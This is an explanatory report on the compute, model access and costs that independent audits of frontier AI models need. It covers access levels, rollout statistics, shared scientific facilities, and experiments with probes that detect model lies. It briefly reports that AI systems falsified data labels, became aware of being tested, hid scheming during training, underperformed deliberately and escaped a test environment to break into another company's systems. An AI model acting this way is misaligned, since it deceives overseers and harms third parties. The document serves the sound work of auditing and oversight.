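# Compute access and the independent auditing of frontier AI models

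## Background: auditing a frontier model and sharing a scientific facility

An audit of a frontier AI model is an outside check on what its developer, the company that trains it, claims about it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for how such audits should work, include models up to a year behind the best. The developer usually also decides who may use the model and on what terms.

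A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. As the model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, from which researchers can sometimes learn things that the final answer does not show. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights on their own servers (closed-weight models) and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive text back.

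Running a model uses computing capacity, or compute, which people in the field measure in GPU-hours (one AI chip working for one hour) or in money. An outsider who wants to test a closed-weight model therefore needs the developer's permission to access it and enough compute to run the tests. At present, the developer usually provides the compute too.

### Claims and how to check them

Some of the claims an auditor checks are that a model lacks a dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, gives the example "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). To check such a claim, an auditor has to look hard for the capability and fail to find it. Much of the work is elicitation, which means trying prompts, tools and settings until the model performs as well as it can. A weak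 search can produce a false negative by missing a capability that the model has.

The search takes compute because dangerous behavior can be rare, and finding it can take many attempts. Evaluators call one complete attempt by a model at one task a rollout. If a model does something dangerous in one rollout out of ten, and the rollouts are independent, 29 of them give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the rate is one in a thousand, the same chance requires about 3,000. These figures cover only one task, with one way of asking.

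Other claims are that a safeguard works, for instance that a filter stops requests for help with weapons. The auditor tests such a claim by attacking the safeguard. It also helps to run the model with the filter off, to see what the filter blocks. One successful attack refutes the claim, but even many failed attacks support it only to the extent that the attackers were skilled.

Claims about training are even harder to verify. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, lists four things a developer should be able to say with confidence. The first is that training never rewarded the model for subverting its developer. The finished model may be poor evidence for this. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a model could start to scheme partway through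 training and have learned to conceal it by the end. An auditor would then need checkpoints (saved copies of the model from during training), the training data, and a record of what the developer did each time a warning sign appeared. The argument depends on scheming being easier to spot during training than afterwards, which Apollo Research thinks is likely but is "very uncertain" about. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in the answer.

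The terms evaluation, verification and audit overlap in ordinary use, and Brundage and colleagues try to distinguish them. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it, such as counting how often a model writes working attack code. Verification checks whether one specific claim is true, such as the developer's figure for how much compute a training run used. An audit draws on both and is a systematic examination, by a qualified outside party, of a company's activities, records, technology and claims. For frontier AI, they add that an audit must have "deep, secure access to non-public information".

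Brundage and colleagues say that nothing fully met this definition at the end of 2025, although they count a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports by METR, an independent evaluator, among the first audits at their lowest level. Most writers use "audit" more loosely, for any outside check of a developer's claims, whether through tests, a reading of records, or both. The Frontier Model Forum avoids the word and speaks of assessments, which may confirm a developer's own tests, apply different methods to the same question, or lend the developer expertise it lacks. The Forum notes that even confirming a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing if it means a comprehensive re-run.

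### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out terms for describing access that later writers have largely adopted.

Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and seeing only its outputs. With it, an evaluator can test whether a well-worded request will get the model to write a working exploit for a given piece of software. Grey-box access also provides some of the model's internal information, often the probability it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator can use those probabilities to estimate, from fewer samples, how likely a dangerous answer is, even if that answer never appeared in testing.

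White-box access is full access to a model's weights and activations, including the freedom to fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples the evaluator chooses. With this access, an evaluator can sometimes tell from the activations that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test, even when its outputs give no sign of it.

Casper and colleagues added their own term, "outside-the-box" access, for information beyond the model itself, such as its training data, code, documentation, internal test results and how the company deploys it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of checking whether the company's monitoring covers all of its deployments, which requires this access because auditors cannot find out by querying the model.

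They also describe a compromise, "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any procedure on the model's internals but cannot copy the weights. In their comparison of techniques, the auditor loses almost nothing under this arrangement. However, the tests have to run wherever the weights are.

The boundaries between black-box, grey-box and white-box access are not firm. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify a version of it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues include the model's raw scores for each possible next word in a package that is mainly black-box access. So saying that an evaluator had "grey-box access" means little without a list of what the evaluator could do.

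*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an audit needs, because it yields concrete evidence about the system under audit, works the same way whatever is inside the system, and lets anyone repeat a query. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that this minimum is not enough. They argue that the space of possible inputs is too large to cover, that auditors tend to find only the problems their own inputs happen to test, and that a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw.

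One argument for black-box access, given in the 2024 paper, is that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. This argument has weakened since then, as it fails if a model behaves differently when its inputs look like a test. In September 2026 Apollo Research reported on three days of testing a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 percent of runs, against 36 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July. But it also verbalized some awareness that it was being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing window, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

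### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Charnock and colleagues use the vocabulary to define three access levels, each of which includes the ones below it. They treat information and time as separate from access to the model itself.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and a switch for the safety filters | Minimal, such as the standing instructions the model runs under, a list of safeguards and statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
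| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | Adds deployment settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and to the filters themselves, and fine-tuning towards any objective | Adds the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

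Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with AL1 access to find only obvious problems. AL2 permits more targeted tests, and they think developers could offer it now. AL3 would probably give the most accurate results, but as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed-weight model. They match the three levels to three standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods). This is their own interpretation, and the code leaves room for others. In practice, access has often fallen short of even AL1. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example.

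Brundage and colleagues grade something else, which is how far a reader may rely on an audit's conclusion. Their four AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1 to AAL-4:

- At AAL-1 an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through an API, and takes much of what the company says at face value.
- AAL-2 takes months and brings in internal documents, staff interviews and a re-run of some of the company's own tests.
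- AAL-3 means a relationship of several years, white-box access to every model, and authority to examine any part of the company.
- AAL-4 aims to catch deliberate deception by the company, to a standard that would satisfy rival states checking on each other.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible. They estimate, very loosely, that the cost rises with the level, from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million a year.

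The access levels do not cover compute. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) criticize the long debate over how much of a model auditors may see for neglecting how much data and compute they need to use that access. Brundage and colleagues, however, list sufficient compute among an auditor's requirements, for re-runs and for running many tests in parallel.

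### Who the evaluators are

Small independent organisations do much of the best-known work. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI systems can do on their own over long tasks. Apollo Research looks for scheming, and Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for analysing how AI agents behave. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) recounts that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, including METR and the firm Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. Outsiders who work inside a developer, on its systems, under an agreement are called embedded evaluators.

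The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which also includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. The network's guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, mentions in passing that these evaluators "will often be resource constrained". University researchers also evaluate models, though historically mostly ones with open weights and data. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do most of the auditing, and prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in financial accounting.

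Evaluators of closed-weight models work within limits that the developer largely sets. Goyal and colleagues describe a case from 2026 in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report. None of these restrictions was a shortage of computing power.

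### Shared scientific facilities

Scientists have long depended on instruments too costly for any one team. A shared facility is an instrument, a computer or a collection of equipment that an institution runs for many outside users. Examples include telescopes, national supercomputers on which users compete for processor time, and synchrotron light sources, which are particle accelerators that produce intense X-rays for studying materials and molecules. Many publicly funded facilities take users from anywhere in the world, according to Physics Today's *Research facilities strive for fair and efficient time allocation* (2024).

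Shared facilities never have enough time to meet demand. They measure the shortage by oversubscription, the time users request divided by the time available. Oversubscription was about nine for the James Webb Space Telescope in the cycle before the article appeared. It was above seven for ALMA, an array of radio dishes in Chile, where about 240 of roughly 1,700 proposals a year received time.

So a facility needs rules for who can use it and for how long. The time it grants to one user is called an allocation, and outside scientists usually judge written proposals for allocations on scientific merit. The facility's own staff check that the instrument can do what a proposal requires. They also keep the machine running and help visitors use it, so a team can do good work with a telescope that none of its members could operate alone. Further rules cover urgent requests, how long a team may keep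 its data to itself, and what a company pays to keep its results secret.

A team that is refused time at a shared facility can apply again, ask for less time, try another facility or work from archived data. An evaluator refused by a developer has fewer options, because no other institution can offer the same closed-weight model. Unlike an observatory, which doesn't control the stars it observes, an AI developer controls the model under study and often the machines used to study it. Could rules like those for telescopes and X-ray sources still get independent evaluators the computing they need, and is computing what they mainly lack?

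## What an audit costs in computing

An auditor can use computing for three kinds of work: sending tasks to a model through an interface, running the weights on machines set aside for the audit, and recording activations or training the model further. Interface tests have a price per attempt. Running the model or training it further requires a minimum number of chips, however small the test.

### Testing through an interface

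Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) recorded the cost of interface tests in unusual detail in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks (fixed sets of automatically scored tasks) in coding, web browsing, scientific work and customer service. Each model acted as an agent, working through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The 21,730 rollouts cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each.

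Developers charge for this work by the token, which is a word or a piece of one. At the September 2025 prices that Kapoor and colleagues used, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million tokens of output, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40. An agent often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens in one rollout, because the model rereads the growing record of its work at each step.

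Costs varied widely around the $1.84 average. One pass of a model through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, and one pass through the most expensive, a set of web-browsing tasks called Online Mind2Web, cost more than $450. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of that benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000. The scaffold (the prompts, tools and control program around the model) also affects the cost. On the same web tasks, one pairing of model and scaffold cost $171 and another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

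Some of the spending produced no usable results. In roughly 40 percent of the failed tasks on three of the benchmarks, the agent ran into a fault in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Kapoor and colleagues also paid for a full set of runs with one customer-service scaffold, then threw out the results after finding that the scaffold contained examples from the test. An auditor can't treat a task that failed because the browser crashed as evidence that a model lacks an ability, and has to pay to run the task again.

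In April 2026 the EvalEval Coalition, a group that promotes shared standards for evaluation data, gathered prices for a wider range of tests in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Any range the table gives for a coding or question-answering test runs from the cheapest pairing of model and scaffold to the most expensive.

| Test | What one run involves | Cost of one run |
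|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairing 50 faults in real software | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answering questions that need web searches and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| RE-Bench | Seven research problems in machine learning, up to eight hours each | $140 to $840, for chips alone |
| MLE-Bench | 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 research papers from scratch | About $9,500 |

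Some of these tests need chips as well as tokens because the agent's task is to train a model. One run of MLE-Bench occupies a small chip for 1,800 hours, which accounts for $2,700 of the $5,500.

Newer models cost about as much. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 prices for three frontier models on five benchmarks, taken from a public leaderboard for software agents. Running the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified once cost $715 with Claude 5, $760 with GPT-5.5 and $935 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Across all five benchmarks, the price per task ranged from $0.74 to $12.48, so $1.84 is still a reasonable mid-range figure.

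All these prices cover a single attempt at each task, and a single attempt can mislead. According to Hugging Face, success on one customer-service benchmark can fall from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when an agent must succeed eight times out of eight. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would have cost about $320,000.

Hugging Face concludes that academics, journalists and government institutes are now limited by money before they are limited by technical means. That is plausible for a university group that wants to test a released model on PaperBench, but it applies less clearly to evaluators of unreleased models, because access to those models isn't sold at a listed price.

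The most expensive single attempts have an agent do one long piece of real work. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which cost about $1,000. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000. It isn't feasible to repeat such tests hundreds of times, so they show what a model can do at its best but give little evidence of how often it does so. The total cost can also be misleading. Writing the app took only $25 of tokens, and 97.5 percent of the bill went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

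### How long each attempt runs

An evaluator also has to decide when to cut an attempt off. A model that fails may have lacked the ability, or it may have run out of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the token limit matters. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

Six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted tasks from five benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. When the record of an attempt grew too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary that the model had written. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but a second model ended the attempt if the answers began to repeat. In half of the attempts, the model received a score for each answer, and in the other half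 it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at each of the 398 tasks under each condition, for a total of 23,880 attempts across the six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit in tokens | Limit in the study | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
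| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the 11.7-point gain amounts to between one and two problems, and it varied a lot from model to model. On Humanity's Last Exam, an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, which rewards repeated guessing. The gain there was 15.5 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when they were not. An auditor should ask which condition resembles real misuse. Someone attacking a computer system finds out at once whether the attack worked, but someone asking for advice on a biological experiment may not.

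The case for larger token limits is stronger on hacking tests. McFadyen and colleagues also drew on earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges, with a limit of 50 million tokens. All ten models were still improving when they reached the limit. On a simulated attack on a company network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, three of five models were still improving. In separate work with the security company Irregular, AISI found that recent models could make productive use of token limits 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

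Even the measured speed of progress depends on the token limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that the length of task models can complete doubled every 40 to 50 days with 50 million tokens per attempt, and every 67 to 91 days with a smaller limit.

Raising the token limit tenfold increases the computing used by less than tenfold, because many attempts stop early. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, 98 percent of attempts ended because the model had begun to repeat itself, and only 2 percent used all their tokens. On TerminalBench, about a third of attempts used all their tokens.

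Published evaluations rarely help auditors budget for this. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 system cards, papers, leaderboards and company posts, and found no cost limit in 57. Two of the four exceptions are AISI's own hacking tests, with caps of $60 and about $80 per attempt. The higher cap is more than 40 times the leaderboard's average. At $60 per attempt, five attempts at each of the 71 challenges could cost up to $21,300 for one model.

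Results also depend on how an evaluator divides the tokens. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total among ten shorter attempts and counted a success if any attempt worked, the average success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath the average barely changed, and three of the newer models did worse.

In a review of ways to measure agents, METR observes that a score at one fixed budget is good enough when performance levels off at fairly low spending. Performance levels off this way on HealthBench but not on the hacking tests, so nobody yet knows what an adequate attempt at those costs.

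### Ruling out a rare behaviour

Testing claims about rare behaviour takes the most attempts. Suppose a developer says that its model practically never falsifies a record of its own work, and an auditor wants to rule out a rate of one rollout in 10,000. At that rate, a product that carries out ten million tasks a day would produce a thousand false records each day.

If the behaviour has probability *p* in each independent rollout, the chance of seeing *n* clean rollouts in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs this chance to fall to 5 percent, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. If *p* is one in 10,000, the auditor needs 29,956 clean rollouts, which cost about $55,000 at $1.84 each. That is more rollouts than the entire leaderboard project ran, and they would support only one claim about one version of one model. They would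 also use a large part of the few hundred thousand dollars that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lightest grade of audit.

The total cost is proportional to the price of a rollout. At the June 2026 prices per task, 30,000 rollouts would cost between about $22,000 and $374,000. At the $80 cap for the simulated network attack, they could cost $2.4 million.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor finds no false records and that the detection method would catch any that occur. If one false record turns up, the auditor needs about 47,400 rollouts instead of 30,000 to rule out the rate, provided there is no second case among them, and the cost rises to $87,000. If the detection method catches only half of the false records, the number of rollouts needed doubles.

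In practice, another model will have to read the 30,000 transcripts, and its use is also billed by the token. Hugging Face illustrates the range of costs with PaperBench, where an attempt at one paper costs about $400. Grading that attempt costs $66 with a small model and about $830 with a stronger one, about twice the price of the attempt itself.

Even then, thirty thousand clean runs on tasks that give a model no reason to falsify anything would provide very little evidence about how it behaves on tasks that do.

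### Running the weights

API prices already include the chips that the model runs on. An auditor who runs the weights has to find those chips.

Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they fill 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Seven chips hold only 987 gigabytes, so one copy of the model needs at least eight. Eight chips leave 128 gigabytes free after the weights are loaded. Most of that space goes to the working memory for each piece of text in progress, so it limits how many rollouts the model can run at once.

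Renting eight chips is not very expensive. Hugging Face prices the H100, an earlier Nvidia chip with less memory than the H200, at $2.50 an hour. Eight H100s would therefore cost $20 an hour, though H200s may cost somewhat more. Charnock and colleagues ask for at least 20 business days of access. Running eight H100s day and night for those four weeks would take 5,376 GPU-hours and cost $13,440, less than the $20,000 that the leaderboard team expected to pay for one model on one web-browsing benchmark.

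One copy of the model may be too slow, however. To complete 30,000 rollouts in four weeks, an auditor has to finish one every 81 seconds. If each takes an hour, about 45 must run at the same time. Whether eight chips can handle that many depends on how much text each rollout involves. Each extra copy requires another eight chips.

Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve the memory. The compressed model can behave a little differently from the original, so the auditor would have to show that the difference doesn't affect the result. The same problem can arise, less visibly, with an API. In the leaderboard study, Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers change the weights behind a model's name without notice, and that resellers may offer differently compressed versions under one name. An auditor with a fixed copy of the weights at least knows that the model stayed the same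 throughout the audit.

Developers of the strongest closed-weight models generally do not publish the models' sizes. The minimum number of chips rises in proportion to model size, so a model five times the size of Kimi K2 would need at least 36 chips.

### Recording activations and retraining

A running model overwrites its activations almost as soon as it has used them. An auditor who wants to study them later has to save them, and they take up far more storage than the text the model processed.

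Kimi K2 processes each token in 61 successive layers, and each layer passes 7,168 numbers on to the next. At two bytes per number, one token produces 61 × 7,168 × 2 = 874,496 bytes, or about 0.87 megabytes. A billion tokens produce about 870,000 gigabytes, which would take eight days to send over a connection of ten gigabits per second. These figures leave out everything the model computes inside each layer.

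A billion tokens is a modest amount for agent tests. The leaderboard's logs contain 2.5 billion, and saving the activations for all of them would take about 2.2 petabytes for a model of this shape. Much of the text is material the agents reread, so a careful auditor would save the activations for each passage only once.

Auditors can avoid most of this storage. Keeping the activations from only one of the 61 layers reduces the storage for a billion tokens to about 14,000 gigabytes, which fits on a few ordinary disks. Auditors can also apply a probe, a small classifier that looks for a particular pattern in the activations, while the model runs, and keep only the probe's score. But they then have to know beforehand what they are looking for, because trying a different probe later means running the model again.

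Fine-tuning is limited instead by the memory on the chips. To run a model, the chips need to hold its weights and some working data. To train it, they also need to hold a gradient for each parameter, which measures how a small change in the parameter would affect the error. The most common training methods also keep two running averages of past gradients, to steady the changes, and a more precise copy of each parameter, because the less precise version would round away such tiny changes.

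In a standard arrangement, the working copy of a parameter takes two bytes, the gradient two, the precise copy four and the two averages eight in total. That makes 16 bytes per parameter, compared with one for running the model. A trillion parameters need 16,000 gigabytes, or at least 114 H200s, not counting the activations that must be stored during training until the gradients have been computed. Servers usually have eight chips each, so the auditor would need 15 servers with fast links between them. At $2.50 per chip per hour, they would cost $300 an hour, compared with $20 for running the model.

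Lower-precision number formats reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning, and low-rank adaptation reduces it much further. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers, so only those need gradients and running averages. The memory needed is then much closer to what running the model takes. This may well be enough for an auditor who wants to remove a model's refusals and see what it does without them. If such light training fails to bring out a hidden ability, full fine-tuning might still succeed.

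### Ways to cut the bill

Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose, even though the price of reaching a given score fell. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that this price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science and mathematics. Their estimate for software engineering is similar but too uncertain to rule out no fall at all. Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model of the day rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models grew larger and wrote out longer reasoning.

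Auditors benefit little from the falling prices. Ordinary customers save money by switching to a newer, cheaper model that does the job as well, but an auditor has to test the model that the claim is about. Gundlach and colleagues found only one case in their data where a closed-weight model's price changed after release. Cheaper models do help auditors with side jobs such as reading transcripts.

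Auditors can also reduce computing by using fewer tasks, which works well on question-and-answer tests. Hugging Face describes a method that cut the computing for HELM, a large test suite from 2022, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another method replaced the 14,000 questions of a general-knowledge test with 100, with an error of about 2 percent. For tests of agents, keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30 to 70 percent of the time cuts computing by a smaller factor of 2 to 3.5. Nobody has a general method for tests in which the agent trains a model.

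These methods are designed to preserve the ranking of models, but an auditor usually needs to know something that rank doesn't show, such as whether a model can carry out a particular attack. The filter for agents also discards the tasks that earlier agents nearly always failed, and a new and dangerous ability would probably appear first on those tasks.

Shi and colleagues shorten the attempts instead. They collected more than 21,000 records of earlier runs and used them to train two small classifiers, one to recognise runs heading for success and the other to recognise runs heading for failure. Once either classifier's confidence score is high enough, the program stops the run and records the predicted result. On SWE-bench Verified, this method stopped about 35 percent of runs early, and 95 percent of the predictions were right. It reduced steps by 26 percent, input tokens by 33 percent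 and output tokens by 29 percent. On a benchmark of tool use, it reduced input tokens by 44 percent. The models' overall scores changed by one or two percentage points on average.

Shi and colleagues recommend the method for teams that test an agent repeatedly during development. They advise against it for final published scores, and it can't work on a new benchmark, which has no earlier runs to learn from. It also works poorly with unfamiliar scaffolds. On TerminalBench, only 69 percent of the classifiers' predictions of success were right at the recommended setting when they had never seen the agent's scaffold. The method is no use for studying rare behaviour, because the classifiers predict whether an agent will complete its task, and an auditor who stops a run at step 20 never sees what the model would have done at step 40.

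AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that reduces the number of attempts an evaluation needs. It keeps sampling where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimate is precise or stable enough. This suits abilities that a model shows fairly often. The tool can save little when an auditor wants to show that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one rollout in 10,000, because that requires many rollouts without the behaviour. But if the claim is false and the behaviour turns up early, the auditor can stop and report it.

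Evaluators could also save money by sharing results. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, and that most publish only a final score, which the others can't build on. The EvalEval Coalition has designed a common format for full results. Hugging Face, which hosts the collection where those results would go, expects that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the compression methods combined, but it gives no calculation.

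Sharing results saves computing when the model has been released and the benchmark is well known. An unreleased model has no public results to reuse. The developer may have some, but an auditor who uses them is trusting the company whose claim is in question. Published results can also spoil a test. In eight cases on one web benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues observed agents finding the official answers online, some of them in the benchmark's own data on Hugging Face.

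## How far computing, model access and queries can replace one another

An audit can need a lot of computing even when computing is not the auditor's main constraint. If a developer refuses to show an auditor its model's activations, more computing may or may not make up for it. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues measured this by giving simulated auditors different amounts of access, data and computing and scoring the results.

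### How the experiment works

Each simulated auditor is a probe, here meaning a small neural network that takes in information about a model and gives the audit's answer. The information may include activations or only outputs. The method has six steps:

1. Choose a question to which the researchers already know the answer, such as how differently a model treats two groups of people.
2. Choose a measure of how close the auditor's answers come to the truth.
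3. Lay out a grid of resources. Access starts with the model's final output, then adds its raw scores, then its hidden layers (the stages of computation inside the network), beginning with the one nearest the output. Data is the number of queries. Compute is the number of parameters in the probe.
4. At each point on the grid, train a probe with only those resources and score it on cases it has not seen.
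5. Repeat with other probe designs and keep the best score for each point.
6. Draw curves through the points that have equal scores, like contour lines on a map.

An auditor can substitute queries for model access if many queries with shallow access work as well as a few queries with deep access. If more of one resource makes no difference to the audit, it cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

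The scores are lower bounds, because a better auditing method might score higher with the same resources. Only a researcher who has full access and knows the right answers can draw the curves, so an auditor can't draw them during a real audit to decide what to ask for.

### Fairness gaps

The first task used 1,650 small classifiers. Each makes a yes-or-no decision about a person from five numbers, including one that marks which of two groups the person belongs to. The probe had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the two groups' average decisions, from 4 to 100 queries.

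When the probe had at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. More model access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor could estimate it by querying the model and subtracting one group's average output from the other's. With *n* queries split evenly between the groups, the standard error of that estimate is at most 1/√*n*, which is 0.1 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000.

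Larger probes helped a lot, which is odd because subtraction takes almost no computing. Some of the benefit probably comes from the probes' design. A probe's input grows with the number of queries, so the smallest probes in the 100-query tests had hidden layers one neuron wide to stay near their parameter limit.

Other questions about bias may need more access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test for language models that uses steering vectors, patterns added to a model's activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. The test often found substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test found little. Altering the inputs in a different way then confirmed the bias, so a better black-box test might have found it too.

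### Swapped answers

In the second task, the developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. They chose substitute inputs that reversed the model's decision but had a similar raw score, so that the swap would be hard to notice.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen swapped response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1.

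Probes that had access only to the decisions stayed at about 0.50, even with 1,400 queries per model or 100,000 parameters. Adding the raw scores raised this by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle one by almost nothing, and the first by 0.05, bringing the result to roughly 0.69. The first hidden layer probably helps because it retains information about the input that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only when the probe used more than the decision.

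No amount of data or compute replaced access in this task, but the experiment's design partly guaranteed this result. The probe evaluates one response at a time, from a model that was not used to train it. A real auditor could question the same model repeatedly and look for contradictory answers, an approach Goyal and colleagues did not test.

The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In one variant, the developer substituted the nearest input with the opposite decision. The substitute's raw score tended to be close to zero, and probes with access to raw scores detected the swaps almost perfectly.

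### Lies by language models

The third task is the closest to auditing a frontier model. Goyal and colleagues used a probe to classify whether replies from four open-weight language models, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, were lies. The model received an instruction to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asked it whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

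These are the average AUROC scores across the four models, for the largest probe:

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe with no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts. Deeper layers added little. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, did about as well as the best neural probes.

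The averages combine very different results for different models. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored 0.86 and 100 transcripts with a hidden layer scored 0.85, so ten times as many transcripts made up for not having the hidden layer. For Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities scored only 0.88, compared with 0.98 for 100 transcripts with a hidden layer.

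Goyal and colleagues then tested the probes on three kinds of lie they had not been trained on. The models denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, chose an option they otherwise treated as wrong, or described their own character falsely. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong-option lies, the probes for the Llama and Mistral models scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing.

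More transcripts of the original kind of lie made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse at detecting new kinds, perhaps because the probes became too specialised. An auditor usually doesn't know beforehand how a model might lie, so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how such a probe would perform in practice.

### What "compute" leaves out

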